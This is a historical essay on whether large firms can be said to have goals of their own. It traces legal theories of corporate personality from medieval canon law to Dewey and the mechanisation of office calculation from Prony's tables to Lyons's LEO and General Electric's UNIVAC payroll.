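# Business computing and the idea of the large firm as a superorganism with its own goals

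## The corporation as artificial person and as living body, to 1926

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a single person, able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Most large businesses are corporations, and people talk about them much as they talk about one another, saying that an oil company wants a pipeline or that a bank regrets an error. Such talk raises the old question of what it could mean to say that a firm wants something its members do not. Lawyers met this question early because they had to decide what a group of people could own and whom to punish when it did wrong. Philosophers and biologists came to it by comparing groups with living things. Organisation theorists and economists took it up in the twentieth century, during the decades when large firms were moving their routine calculations to machines.

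Here, a firm's members are the employees, managers and directors who do its work. Shareholders count separately because they may do no work there, although company law often calls them members too.

A hypothetical haulage company buys a smaller rival every year. Its chief executive privately thinks the buying has gone too far, its drivers dread each merger, and most shareholders would rather have the money as dividends. The buying continues because the bonus scheme rewards growth in turnover and the acquisitions department has a budget to spend. Someone remarks that the company wants to grow.

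On a figurative reading, the remark that a company wants to grow is shorthand for a longer account of bonuses and budgets, and anyone who knows that account can do without the remark. On a predictive reading, the remark is justified if it helps outsiders forecast what the company will do. An outsider who assumes that the company has growth as its goal, and will do whatever serves that goal, can forecast its next bid without knowing anyone who works there, just as a gardener does well to suppose that a vine wants light. On the literal reading, the company really is an agent. Something in its organisation functions as a goal, persists as people come and go, and steers what the company does, whether or not outsiders find it useful to say so.

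These readings call for different evidence, and people can easily slip from one to another, usually by concluding that a firm is a real agent because treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. Taken literally, the idea could mean that the firm is a group agent or that it is a superorganism. A group agent is a group that forms its own judgements and goals and acts on them with some consistency. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have made a well-known modern case that such groups exist. A superorganism is a group of organisms, such as an ant colony, so closely integrated that it functions as one organism. A group could be an agent without being a superorganism. A committee that reasons carefully, for example, is a candidate for group agency even though its members lead separate lives.

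On any of the readings, it also helps to separate a firm's official goal, the one it says it pursues, from its operative goal, the one its decisions actually serve. The haulage company may promise reliable deliveries in its annual report, but its record of bids suggests that its operative goal is growth.

### The artificial person

The legal picture of the corporation as an artificial person owes a great deal to the medieval church. In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1926) credited Pope Innocent IV, who reigned from 1243 to 1254, with spreading the doctrine, if not inventing it. Innocent held that a cathedral chapter (the body of clergy attached to a cathedral) has neither a body nor a will, so nobody can excommunicate it. Under this fiction theory, only human beings are real persons and the group is just a name, so any excommunication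 had to fall on each of the clergy individually.

Dewey distinguished this from the concession theory, which developed alongside the national state. Guilds, communes and religious congregations rivalled the authority of kings, whose lawyers answered that no group may act as a body unless the ruler has granted it the power. The concession theory concerns who licensed the group, and a person can hold it without deciding whether the group is real.

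Both ideas recur in English law. Elizabeth I's 1568 charter for the Mines Royal made a list of named men into "one body politic" and also left them a "perpetual society of themselves". In *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History* (2021), the company lawyer Susan Watson sees a lasting paradox here, in that the corporation both includes its people and is separate from them.

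Later lawyers repeated the description of a corporation given in the case of Sutton's Hospital (1612). Thomas Sutton, a coal-mine owner and moneylender, had left a large part of his estate to a charitable hospital and school at the London Charterhouse. His other heirs argued that the charity could not take the money because it had not been properly constituted. No hospital was operating yet, and without one, they said, the corporation would consist of idle and merely "mathematical" governors. The judges ruled against them. Sir Edward Coke, who reported the case, explained that a hospital existing only in intention could support the name of a corporation, because the corporation itself was "invisible, immortal" and rested only in the consideration of the law. It could not commit treason, be outlawed or swear fealty. It could not be excommunicated, since it had no soul, and it could appear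 in court only through an attorney. Once the king had duly created it, it could sue, acquire property and use a seal, whether or not the charter listed these powers.

In Coke's account, Sutton's hospital could own land before it had any patients, but Coke never describes the corporation as wanting anything.

Forty years later Thomas Hobbes combined the legal idea of an artificial person with the image of a living body. In *Leviathan* (1651) he described the state as an artificial man, and in the chapter *Of Systems Subject, Politicall, and Private* he compared groups of people with one interest or one business to the muscles of a natural body. The regular groups act through a representative, either one man or an assembly. In his chapter *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution* of a commonwealth, he complained that a great number of corporations were like lesser commonwealths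 inside a greater one, "like wormes in the entrayles of a natural man". The simile hints that a corporation has ends of its own, since a worm feeds off its host and lives for itself. But the fear of rival powers within the state is enough to explain the complaint, and a corporation could be such a power even if it were only a group of ambitious men.

Six years after *Leviathan*, the East India Company's charter of 1657 required it to have a single permanent stock, and Watson dates the modern corporation from about this point. Until then the company had raised separate joint stocks, or pools of capital, each for a voyage or a series of voyages, and had wound them up afterwards. Several pools could run at once with different subscribers. Under the new system, everyone who belonged to the company soon had to hold shares in it, and double-entry bookkeeping kept the company's capital separate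 from the people who had put it in. The change also meant that shareholders could no longer control the fund directly or overrule the elected "committees", as the company then called its directors. On Watson's account, the board therefore came to serve the shareholders' capital rather than the shareholders themselves.

A shareholder who needs cash this year might want the company to sell its ships, but a board whose task is to grow a fund with no end date can refuse him. Growing a stock of capital that will outlast everyone involved is therefore a candidate for a goal that the firm has and that the people around it may not share.

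It is less clear how strong a candidate it is. The directors swore an oath to act in the interests of all the stockholders, and Watson herself holds that shareholders gain in the end when a board looks after the fund, through dividends and the rising value of their shares. The separation was also not steady. English lawyers of the mid-nineteenth century again treated companies as a kind of partnership, and the House of Lords did not firmly describe the company as a different person from the people who had signed up to form it until Salomon v Salomon (1897). The charter of 1657 establishes a separation in law and in the account books, but whether the directors put the fund ahead of the shareholders, or ahead of their own pockets, can be judged only from their decisions.

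Lawyers meanwhile went on defining the corporation without assuming much about its inner life. The barrister Stewart Kyd, in *A treatise on the law of corporations* (1793), called it a collection of many individuals united in one body, with perpetual succession and a legal capacity to act in several respects as an individual. An American law dictionary quoted this definition decades later in its entry *Corporation*. Chief Justice John Marshall left the individuals out of his description in the Dartmouth College case of 1819, calling the corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", a mere creature of the law that made it. New Hampshire had tried to rewrite the college's charter, and the Supreme Court held that the state could not remake at will a corporation created by charter.

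The historians Lamoreaux and Novak, introducing a volume on American corporations, argue that Marshall's principle governed deep into the twentieth century and that corporations never received the full set of rights belonging to human beings. People formed them to hold property and go to court in a collective name. Dewey had written sardonically that judges managed to declare corporations artificial and fictitious and yet in possession of all the natural rights of an individual. He was referring to the decisions that a business corporation counts as a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment to the American constitution. His sentence overstates the rights corporations had, and Lamoreaux and Novak's account is more reliable on that point, but his criticism of the judges' reasoning has some force. Dewey noticed that a company held clear title to its property as an entity, yet its lawyers could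 plead that it was only a fiction when someone tried to hold it to obligations of a more moral kind. The "real" persons behind it, a large and changing body of shareholders, were by then very hard to reach.

### The living body

Writers had compared societies with living bodies and minds since Plato, who matched councillors, soldiers and craftsmen to reason, will and passion. In *The Social Organism* (1860), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer accepted the comparison but thought Plato and Hobbes had made two mistakes. They had likened society specifically to a human being, without justification, and they had assumed that people construct societies deliberately, as a watchmaker makes a watch. Spencer thought it absurd for Hobbes to describe the state as an organism and then explain its origin as if it were a machine. He argued that societies grow, and that nobody had ordered Lancashire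 to make cotton goods or Staffordshire to make pots. People pursuing their own livelihoods had produced that division of labour without intending it, and for a long time almost without noticing it.

Spencer had described an order with a definite shape that no one in it had chosen. The description fits a firm less well than an economy, because a firm has founders and a charter, and somebody decided what it was for.

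He listed four likenesses between societies and organisms. Both start small and grow, and both become more complex as they do. Their parts come to depend on one another until none can live without the rest, and the whole outlives its units. He illustrated the last point with businesses. In manufacturing towns, he observed, many firms carry on for generations under the descendants or successors of their founders, much as an organ persists while its cells work for a time, disappear and are replaced.

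Spencer set four differences against these. The first three were that a society has no definite outer form, that its living units are scattered instead of forming a continuous mass, and that they can move about. He quickly replied that plants and the lower animals are often shapeless too, that some simple creatures consist of parts dispersed through a jelly, and that a manufacturer who is free to roam in private life carries on his business in the same place for decades. He had more trouble with the fourth difference, that in an animal only a special tissue has feeling, whereas in a society all the members have it.

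For this reason, Spencer had a reservation about the whole comparison between a society and an animal. The other parts of an animal should serve its nervous system, because that is where its happiness and misery occur. In a society, each citizen feels separately, and the community as a whole has no "corporate consciousness". He concluded that the state exists for the benefit of its citizens, and that no supposed benefit to the state can justify sacrificing them. He confused the point by adding that the labouring classes feel less keenly than cultivated people do. He offered no evidence for this claim, and his argument does not need it.

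Spencer was writing about nations, in which a firm is at most part of an organ, but his reservation also applies to companies. If a company has no feelings beyond those of the people in it, nothing can be good or bad for it in the way that things are good or bad for them. "For the good of the company" is then a reason to act only if it refers to the good of people. This argument is about welfare and leaves open whether a company has goals, since the haulage company would go on buying its rivals whether or not it felt anything.

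Spencer kept to the comparison in a later chapter, "A Society Is an Organism", basing it on the permanent relations among the parts. He dismissed, almost in passing, the idea that a whole made of living parts might resemble a lifeless one. Others drew different conclusions from the comparison. Elwick, writing on Spencer's biology and politics, contrasts him with his friend Thomas Henry Huxley, who began his scientific career studying the same invertebrates. Spencer saw the organism as something like a republic, but Huxley saw it as a body under the authority of its brain and denied that compound organisms were even possible. Calling a firm an organism therefore tells us rather little unless we know which of these kinds of organism the speaker has in mind.

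In "The Ant-Colony as an Organism" (1911), the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is literally an organism, since it feeds, reproduces and defends itself as a unit. He compared the queen and males to the reproductive cells and the workers to the rest of the body. Biologists have since attached conditions to the word "superorganism" that a loose resemblance does not meet. Even without those conditions, the analogy with firms has a gap, because a worker ant that leaves no offspring of its own has little to gain at the colony's expense, while an employee has a family to support and can resign.

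The German jurist Otto von Gierke held that groups have a will, whereas Spencer had denied society a consciousness and Wheeler's account of the colony did not require one. The drafting of Germany's civil code gave Gierke a practical occasion for his argument. Scholars who built on Roman law followed Friedrich Carl von Savigny in treating corporate bodies as fictions, and Gierke, who sided with the native Germanic tradition, answered that they were real. The English legal historian Frederic William Maitland, who translated part of Gierke's work, summarised his view that the corporate body is a living organism and a real person that "itself can will, itself can act". This is the literal reading with hardly any qualification. Dewey doubted that either man accepted every bodily analogy that such language suggests, but he was sure that they meant the claim about the will.

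Maitland leaned towards Gierke but never fully committed himself. His essay on the corporation sole began from the formula he thought orthodox since Coke's day, that persons are either natural or artificial, and that men are the only natural persons and corporations the only artificial ones. Elsewhere, as Dewey reports, he called the corporation a "right-and-duty-bearing unit". A corporation cannot marry, but many legal statements about x and y hold whether x and y are two men, two corporations or one of each. Maitland also observed that English lawyers had avoided many of the German difficulties by using trusts, in which some people hold property for the benefit of others, without asking the state to confer personality on anyone. It often struck him that moral personality is greatest where legal personality is least. Dewey thought this observation could also be used against the view that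 the law recognises personality where it finds a common will, because the family is about as close a union of feeling and will as human beings manage, yet it is not a legal person.

*A matter of discretion*, a paper on American legal thought between 1890 and 1929, describes how these ideas reached the United States, where Gierke and Maitland inspired new work on the corporation by Richard T. Ely, Ernst Freund and Dewey.

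### Dewey's objection

Dewey, who was not a lawyer, concluded that much of the dispute was unnecessary, because "person" in law means whatever the law makes it mean. A merchant who calls a wine dry does not claim that it has the properties of dry solids. Similarly, the old common law called an illegitimate child *filius nullius*, nobody's son, meaning that the child lacked the rights of a legitimate heir. No judge understood the term to deny that the child had a father. A judge who calls a company a person likewise says that it has certain rights and duties, without saying whether it has a will.

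Dewey thought that Gierke's supporters and opponents both assumed a thing must have some inner nature before it can bear rights, and disagreed about whether groups have it. He proposed to define a legal person by its effects instead, following the rule of Charles S. Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, that our conception of a thing's practical effects is the whole of our conception of the thing. On this view, a tree is not a legal person because it goes on exactly as before whatever rights or duties anyone ascribes to it. Human beings and companies, however, act differently according to the rights and duties they have. Which bodies respond in this way is a question of fact, but whether to call them all "persons" is a choice of wording.

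The historical half of his argument is stronger. If a theory of personality could settle disputes, people who held the same theory should have reached the same conclusions, but they did not. Some writers made the state a person to place it above the law, since such a person answers only to God, while others did so to bring it under the law, since a person has duties. People who wanted to make a trade union liable treated it as a real person. Those who wanted to hinder collective bargaining treated it as a set of separate workers, but this could also protect the union's property, because the individual workers had nothing worth seizing. The fiction theory, which had helped a pope hold every priest in a chapter responsible, later helped American companies whose shareholders no one could hold responsible.

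Dewey arguably proves less than he supposed. Opposing sides can use the same theory without its being false or empty, just as people use arithmetic both to attack budgets and to defend them. His argument does support the narrower point needed here, that calling a corporation a person does not by itself decide who should be held liable. That also depends on which rights and duties this person has, which is usually the point in dispute.

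Almost every English defender of real personality liked to quote the jurist A. V. Dicey, who had written that people who bind themselves together for a common purpose create a body that differs from them "by the very nature of things" and not by a fiction of law. Dewey in effect agreed, and asked why that should bear on personality. He accepted that corporate action has a social reality behind it, but he objected to settling what that reality is by arguing over the word "person".

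Dewey also did not rule out that a company might have a will, in the only sense of the word he allowed. For him "will", like "neglect", names certain consequences that people can detect, not a hidden force. In that sense, one could look for Gierke's group will by examining whether a company's decisions over the years fit together as a person's do when he is pursuing a goal. Such a test could support the predictive reading but not easily the literal one, because Dewey's definition leaves out the inner fact on which the two readings differ.

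He set aside the subject of responsibility and guilt altogether. In a footnote he acknowledged that these ideas had long been tied to the idea of will, but said they would need a paper of their own and suggested that the connection was now only of historical interest. He seems to have dismissed it too quickly. Although a judge can usually decide a contract case without asking whether a company had a mind to intend anything, a judge in a fraud trial has to find the intention somewhere. If he looks for it in the heads of the employees, he may discover that each of them held only part of it.

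## Business calculation from clerks to the first office computers, 1832 to 1960

Employers had learned to divide a calculation among people who each did only part of it well before judges had to look for a company's intentions in the heads of several employees. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, the English mathematician Charles Babbage (1832) took his main example from France, where the revolutionary government wanted mathematical tables for its new decimal measures. The engineer Gaspard de Prony had promised tables that included the logarithms of every number from 1 to 200,000, but he realised that even with three or four able helpers he would not live to finish. In his *Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, de Prony recalled opening a copy of Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop and finding the chapter on the division of labour, where Smith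 explains how a workshop makes pins faster by giving each worker one small step. De Prony decided to make logarithms in the same way.

Five or six of the best mathematicians in France chose the formulas that many people could most easily work through at the same time. Seven or eight others, who knew a good deal of mathematics, turned the formulas into starting numbers and checked the completed calculations. Between sixty and eighty human calculators filled in the tables, using only addition and subtraction.

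Babbage used a table of squares to show how a human calculator could work by addition alone. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 rise by steps of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each step is 2 larger than the one before. A calculator who has reached 25 by a step of 9 adds 2 to get the next step, 11, and adds 11 to 25 to get 36. He can continue indefinitely without multiplying anything or knowing what a square is. The differences between logarithms never become constant, but the same procedure is accurate enough over a short stretch of the table. Someone who knows more mathematics then has to supply new starting numbers.

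Nine in ten of Prony's calculators knew no arithmetic beyond the two operations they used. Babbage reported that they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more, but he gave no error counts. Prony guarded against errors by having two workshops do the same calculations separately and comparing their results.

Babbage argued that an employer who divides up a process can save on wages by buying exactly the skill that each step needs. Workers in the English pin trade earned from 4½d. to 6s. a day, depending on their task, and Babbage calculated that pins would cost three and three-quarter times as much if the best-paid man did every task. Paying an accomplished mathematician to spend his day adding wastes money in the same way. Babbage was building a calculating engine, and he expected it to replace all the human calculators who only added and subtracted. He also noted that dividing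 labour is profitable only where demand is great and the employer has a large capital, so it suited big establishments better than small ones.

Most of the people working on Prony's project did not need to understand its purpose, let alone share it. The goal was still Prony's and the government's, not the project's own. But the arrangement did make the calculators interchangeable. If one fell ill, another could take over his column of figures without changing the resulting table.

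### Clerks and punched cards

Businesses with many small transactions organised their offices in a similar way. The historian Martin Campbell-Kelly dates what he calls the industrialised office, with several hundred clerks, to the 1850s, in a summary of his research in Omniorthogonal's *Victorian Data Processing* (2007). He has studied the Prudential Assurance Company in London, which sold small life policies to working people. It had 300 clerks by 1876, according to Campbell-Kelly and William Aspray, as quoted by the Early Office Museum.

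Some of these clerks were women, whom the Prudential had begun to employ in 1871. The Chartered Insurance Institute's *Women in the office of yesteryear* describes the repetitive work insurers gave them, such as copying letters and filling in forms. In 1874 a director of the Prudential defended employing women by saying that they did a class of work that the company could not get male clerks to do satisfactorily. Insurers made women leave when they married, which gave the companies a strong reason to arrange the work so that newcomers could learn it quickly.

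Working-class life insurance needed many clerks because agents collected very small premiums, perhaps a dime in the United States, from each home every week. A policyholder could therefore miss fifty-two payments a year instead of one. The office had to credit each payment, follow up each missed one, work out each agent's commission, and keep every record accurate for the life of the policy, which could be more than half a century. Yates (1993), in *Co-evolution of Information Processing Technology and Use*, notes that the London Prudential handled all this with few mechanical aids from the 1870s until well into the twentieth century, so an insurer could evidently reach this scale mainly by organising clerks.

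American insurers turned to machines sooner. In 1890 twenty-five actuaries, the mathematicians who calculate insurance risks, went to see the punched-card equipment that Herman Hollerith had developed for the United States census. The card that became standard early in the twentieth century had 45 columns, each with places for the digits 0 to 9, and the position of a hole in a column recorded a digit.

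Suppose an insurer wants to know how many of its policyholders in a certain trade died in their forties. An operator first punches a card for each policy, recording the trade, the age at death and other details as numbers. A sorting machine then separates the cards by one column at a time into eleven groups, one for each digit and one for cards with no hole in that column. If the code for the trade has two digits, the cards go through twice. Another machine, the tabulator, counts the cards in the chosen group or adds up the sums insured. In the early years, its operator read the total off a dial and wrote it down. The operators do not need to know anything about mortality, because an actuary has already decided what to record and how to group it.

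The machines fell short of this description at first. An actuary at the Travellers Insurance Company complained that setting up the tabulator for a new question took up all the time the machine saved. The company kept Hollerith's card punches but sorted the cards with knitting needles, which clerks pushed through the holes. John Gore, the actuary of the American Prudential (unconnected with the London company), found Hollerith's sorting too slow and designed his own sorter, which his brother-in-law built. By 1895 it was handling 250 cards a minute. The Actuarial Society of America chose it for a joint study of mortality in 1902, but Gore's cards were smaller than Hollerith's, so the society had to collect less information about each person.

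When New York Life moved its mortality studies to Hollerith's machines in 1909, its actuary Arthur Hunter expected savings on clerks' wages to cover the cost in three to five years. To catch errors, the company had the work done twice, as in Prony's double workshop. It had each policy punched twice, independently, on cards of different colours, and a clerk then laid one card over the other and held them up to the light.

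The insurers still lacked tabulators that could print. Metropolitan Life, the largest of them, hired the inventor J. Royden Peirce to build one that would print details from each card along with the totals, and Hollerith's rival James Powers offered a printing tabulator commercially. With printing, insurers could use the cards to produce lists and records for everyday office use as well as statistics. By 1951 the American Prudential employed 600 tabulating staff in thirteen separate installations and spent more than $1.6 million a year on their salaries.

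### Lyons builds its own computer

J. Lyons & Co., a British caterer, was the first firm to put routine office work on an electronic computer. It ran teashops and hotels, baked bread and cakes, blended tea and made ice cream, and it had to account for an enormous number of small sales. John Simmons, a Cambridge mathematician who joined in the early 1920s, was responsible for improving its office methods, and in 1932 he set up a department called Systems Research to do this. In 1947 he sent two senior managers, Raymond Thompson and Oliver Standingford, to the United States to learn what American offices had invented during the war. According to Frank Land's *The story of LEO*, they found little of use except the first electronic computers. Land, a professor of information systems, later programmed the computer that resulted from the trip, so he writes partly as a participant.

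In Section D of their *American Tour Report*, Thompson and Standingford (1947) were interested in ENIAC, the electronic calculator built at the University of Pennsylvania, because such a machine could hold information and instructions in a memory, compare two figures and act on the difference, all at electronic speed. They sketched how it might handle invoices, letters and wages. They thought journalists who wrote of an "Electronic Brain" had credited ENIAC with powers of reasoning and judgement that it did not have and never could have.

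Few of the people they met had thought of this. Herman Goldstine, who had overseen the research for ENIAC, had not realised how much an office could do with such a machine, but he took to the idea. IBM seemed to want electronics only as an addition to punched cards, and the American Prudential was the only commercial company they found actively interested. Goldstine put them in touch with Douglas Hartree and Maurice Wilkes at Cambridge, where Wilkes was building a computer called EDSAC for the university's scientists. The Cambridge team reckoned that another £2,000 would greatly speed up the work.

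Lyons could have waited to buy a machine, probably from an American maker, but Thompson and Standingford warned that manufacturers who heard nothing from businesses might well build for mathematics and census work. They set out five ways to proceed, from backing Cambridge to lobbying the government, and the board combined two of them. According to the LEO Computers Society's summary of Wilkes's memoirs, Lyons supported EDSAC by donating £3,000 and lending an employee, Ernest Lenaerts. In return, it could draw on the design for a machine of its own. After failing to find a contractor in 1948, Lyons recruited the engineer John Pinkerton from Cambridge and built the Lyons Electronic Office, or LEO, on its own premises in west London.

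LEO kept EDSAC's basic processor but had twice the memory and far more input and output equipment. A scientist may run one long calculation on a few numbers, but an office repeats a short calculation thousands of times on different numbers, and the computer stands idle if it has to wait for them. To reduce this waiting, Lyons ordered a magnetic-tape system from Standard Telephones and Cables, at an estimated cost of £16,000 according to Our Computer Heritage. By October 1952 Lyons's engineers were planning how to manage without Standard's equipment, and the LEO of 1954 used punched cards, paper tape and a printer that produced 100 lines a minute.

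Thompson's *Use of Electronic Calculator on a Clerical Job* recommended the weekly valuation of the bakeries' output and sales as LEO's first job because it needed little data and produced short results, so LEO could do it before the faster equipment was ready. According to the Computer History Museum's *From Cambridge to Café*, the job calculated the goods' cost and profit margin.

Writers date this first job differently, mostly because they count different events. LEO ran a simple test program in February 1951, and in May the managers held a dinner, whose menu the University of Warwick lists among its papers, to celebrate a successful demonstration of clerical work. On 5 September the bakery program ran on real data from 3.50 to 5.35 without a fault. Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024) counts this as the first business application, but the LEO Computers Society's *LEO Moments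 in History* describes it as an experiment to test the hardware, which seems the better description. Further runs followed from late October. The archivist who catalogued Thompson (1952), *Reports on carrying out of Bakery Valuations job*, dates the job's completion to 30 November 1951, and Land (2012), in *Remembering LEO*, also places the first regular job with a deadline in November.

David Caminer had come from Systems Research to run the programming. On 13 December 1951, after regular service had begun, he was still discussing errors in the results with the offices that used them, in *Memo regarding P1/3 Bakery Valuations* (Caminer, 1951).

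Lyons took longer to move its payroll to LEO, because a late payroll would leave staff without their wages. It ran a successful trial on 1 January 1953 but waited until December to use LEO for the regular payroll. The Centre for Computing History's *L1 Payroll Job Specification Draft* (1954) dates the regular runs, for the bakery staff, from 1954. The change therefore came in the winter of 1953 to 1954, though some chronologies could give the impression that it came with the trial about a year earlier.

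### The payroll figures

A year later the managers wanted to extend the service to all their employees, and they estimated the cost and savings. Hemy (1955), in *L1*, proposed a charge of 6d. per employee, based on a calculating time of 2.515 seconds. Three weeks later Gregory (1955), in *L1 Payroll*, sent Simmons a forecast from Systems Research that LEO would need 14 hours a week for the wages of Lyons's 21,000 employees and would save the work of 59 clerks.

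The 14-hour figure is slightly too low for the headcount. At 2.515 seconds each, 21,000 employees take 52,815 seconds, or about 14 hours and 40 minutes. Fourteen hours is almost exactly right for 20,000 employees, the number in a Lyons schedule from the previous summer, so someone may have updated the headcount without recalculating the time. The difference hardly affects the case for the machine.

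According to a much quoted comparison, LEO took 1.5 seconds to do a wage calculation that took an experienced clerk eight minutes. Our Computer Heritage repeats it from a website on the history of Lyons. The eight minutes are believable. If 59 clerks worked forty hours a week on 21,000 wages, they spent nearly seven minutes on each, and a clerk who did the whole calculation alone could well have needed eight. The 1.5 seconds are harder to accept, because Lyons's own staff used a figure of 2.515 seconds when setting a charge. At that speed, LEO was about 190 times as fast as the clerk, rather than 320.

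Both ratios leave out the paper, but Hemy's charge also covered punched cards, pre-printed payslips and 0.3 minutes for perforating the payslips. If that time is per employee, like his other items, perforating took 18 seconds, seven times as long as the calculation. LEO would still have been more than twenty times as fast as the clerk, but most of the time would have gone on handling the results. At 6d. a head, processing the whole payroll would have cost £525 a week.

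### An order on its way through the machine

Caminer used invoicing as a worked example in a draft chapter for a layman's guide, the Centre for Computing History's *Analysing Clerical Work for LEO*. He imagined a firm with 50,000 customers and 400 travelling salesmen. Every day, the salesmen post orders from 10,000 customers to head office. A typical order has about twenty items. Prices are stable, but some customers get a discount, and each customer has a credit limit.

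Staff at head office turn each order into code numbers for the customer, the goods and the quantities. The machine takes in the day's orders through one channel and other data, such as prices, through another. For every item it multiplies the price by the quantity and adds the result to the invoice. It can also take off any discount and compare the total with the customer's credit limit. Marks in the data, which Caminer called signposts, show where one order ends and the next begins. At the end of each order the machine prints the invoice on a continuous roll of pre-printed paper, with up to six carbon copies, and records figures on tape for later jobs. After the last order it produces the day's summaries, including sales for each group of salesmen and control totals that the accounts staff can use to check that nothing has gone missing.

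A sales manager could use the summaries to compare his groups of salesmen before the week ended. Land recalls that LEO's reports often reached managers at the end of the day they described, in time for them to respond.

At LEO's speed of 80 multiplications a second, the 200,000 items in Caminer's example need about 42 minutes of multiplying. In real work at Lyons, too, calculating took a small share of the time. Caminer's June 1954 timetable of LEO's jobs, the Centre for Computing History's *LEO Loading*, lists 17.5 hours of calculating a week for the bakery invoices and 605 hours of "recording", which apparently meant putting down data and results. A week has 168 hours, so several machines or people must have done the recording at the same time. For ice cream, LEO needed a quarter of a second for each of 35,000 dealers, or about two and a half hours in all, while the recording took 140 hours.

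The timetable also had to fit the business. The tea-blending figures arrived on Friday evening or Saturday morning, and the Greenford factory needed the answers by ten o'clock on Monday to start blending. Caminer wrote "Not practical" on his own copy as his first comment on the second half of the plan.

### General Electric's troubled payroll

In 1954 General Electric became the first American company to buy a computer mainly for office work. It bought a UNIVAC I from the office-machine maker Remington Rand for its new appliance works in Louisville, Kentucky. Contemporary estimates put the hardware for a typical large installation at about $2 million. A General Electric manager claimed in the *Harvard Business Review* that the machine could pay for itself by spending two hours a day on the payroll of just 5,000 employees, and that any other work it did would be profit.

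Burton Grad, who programmed the Louisville machine, wrote in his memoir *The First Commercial Computer Application at General Electric* (2007) that the company wanted automation partly to cut costs and partly to depend less on its unionised workers, since a plant with fewer of them would suffer less from strikes. It assigned a large team to computerising the payroll, drawn from its own accounting staff, an outside accounting firm and the computer's maker. Grad's job was to program manufacturing control for the department that made dishwashers and waste disposers. He spent three months in Louisville designing and writing the programs and three more in New York correcting them. His programs were working when the machine arrived in early 1955, long before the payroll programs were.

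Programming was slow because the UNIVAC came with no software to help programmers. Grad wrote each instruction in machine code and specified the memory address of each number. If anyone added an item to a record, he usually had to change those addresses throughout the program.

Grad wonders whether the payroll suffered from having too many people on it, since newcomers to a programming project take up the time of everyone already there. That explanation favors him, because he finished first and worked nearly alone. Payroll was also hard in itself, with tax, overtime, union dues and holidays to get right for every person every week. But it did not have to go as badly as it had at Louisville. Grad's memoir describes another General Electric payroll, at Schenectady, which a well-planned project under Jim Pontius put on an IBM 702 in months. Better management was not the only difference, since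 the 702 was also easier to program than the UNIVAC.

News of the trouble worried other possible buyers. The Computer History Museum's *Making UNIVAC a Business* dates full operation of General Electric's Louisville machine to 1956, after which it saved the company much time on sales reports and other calculations. But sorting records on magnetic tape took many passes, and machine time cost more than clerks' time, so General Electric eventually had three clerks put the printed pay cheques in order by hand.

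### How far computers replaced tabulators

The computers that companies bought in the 1950s were closer to faster tabulators, although salesmen and consultants promised that computers would abolish most clerical work, and some added that they would soon help to manage the firm. When the National Office Management Association surveyed American firms in 1957, half of the largest, those with more than 5,000 office workers, had at least one large computer, and all of that half still used punched-card machines as well. Sales statistics, payroll and stock control were the most common office jobs for both punched cards and computers. A group at Harvard Business School that studied the early installations concluded that the new methods merely extended the existing punched-card ones.

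Firms had sound reasons to put payroll on a computer. Many already had their payroll data on cards, and the job came round every week in the same form. It involved enough arithmetic to justify a machine, and moving it to a computer did not upset the managers of other departments. Computers in the 1950s needed cards because nobody could type data straight into their memories. IBM's popular 650 rented for about $3,750 a month, and its first version could not print without a tabulator. Large machines needed a crew of operators to load tapes, restart failed jobs and feed the printers, and the obvious people to hire were the men who had run the tabulators.

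Many companies ordered computers before anyone could show them a saving, which is harder to explain. They usually justified the order with a feasibility study, in which a team compared the cost of a computer with that of the clerks and card machines it would replace. Much of this was guesswork. Estimates of running time could be wrong by a factor of ten, and teams treated programming as a one-time expense when it turned out to be a permanent and growing one. In 1956 the writer Howard Levin showed that, on the accepted figures, buying a computer made sense if it lasted ten years, but neither buying nor renting did if it lasted five. By the end of the decade transistors had made the machines he wrote about obsolete, though owners could keep using them, and Lyons kept LEO running until January 1965.

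John Dearden, a well-known sceptic, later remarked that in many firms the only real decision managers made was to start the study. After that it was almost impossible to stop. The team had spent months learning about computers, and its members could expect to run the new department if the firm bought one. Managers also found it awkward to reject a study they had asked for. These motives explain a run of such purchases just as well as the idea that the company itself wants computers, in the way that the haulage company wants to grow.

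The clerical savings were often disappointing too. Early estimates assumed that a computer would replace nearly all the clerks in the work it took over. Later studies estimated that it could replace at most a quarter of them, and possibly none, though many firms said they had at least slowed the growth of their clerical staff. The Lyons figure of 59 clerks was also a forecast, and a modest one for a company with 21,000 employees.

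### What went into the program

One reason for the disappointment was that clerks had been doing more than their job descriptions suggested. In 1953 the computer salesman Richard Sprague told a meeting of punched-card supervisors that a programmer could put all their operators' rules into the machine, along with every exceptional case that had arisen or was likely to. When firms transferred their files, they found the paper records full of errors and inconsistencies, and one American insurance company spent $12 million getting its files ready. Clerks who knew the customers had presumably been working round these problems for years without anyone writing down how.

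The order of the steps, the arithmetic and simple comparisons, such as whether a total exceeds a limit, did move into written procedure. Lyons had begun writing these down before LEO was ready for regular work. In June 1951 Badham sent his colleagues *Bakery Sales Valuations* (Badham, 1951), which contained a timetable for passing documents between departments and specimen sheets showing each stage of the method. In his chapter, Caminer went further and told planners not to take the existing division of tasks between departments for granted, because one computer job might serve two departments that used the same data.

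People still had to choose what to measure, supply the data on time, notice when a result looked absurd and decide what to do about it. After the first year of bakery valuations, Gregory reported to Simmons on difficulties with various bakery departments (*Memo regarding Bakery Valuations Job P 1/3*, 1952). LEO could calculate the margin on a cake every week, but a manager had to decide whether to keep baking a cake that lost money but drew in customers who bought other things.

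Credit limits fell somewhere between the two. A clerk who knew that a grocer always paid after Christmas could quietly let a large December order through. Once the limit was a number in the customer's record, the program checked every order against it in the same way, whoever was on duty, and kept doing so after the manager who set it had left, until somebody changed it.

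## What organisation theorists meant by a firm's goals, 1932 to 1967

A rule such as a credit limit can outlast the manager who set it, which raises the question of whose purposes it serves. The traditional answer was the shareholders', but American writers were already challenging that answer twenty years before LEO ran its first bakery job.

### Who controlled the largest companies

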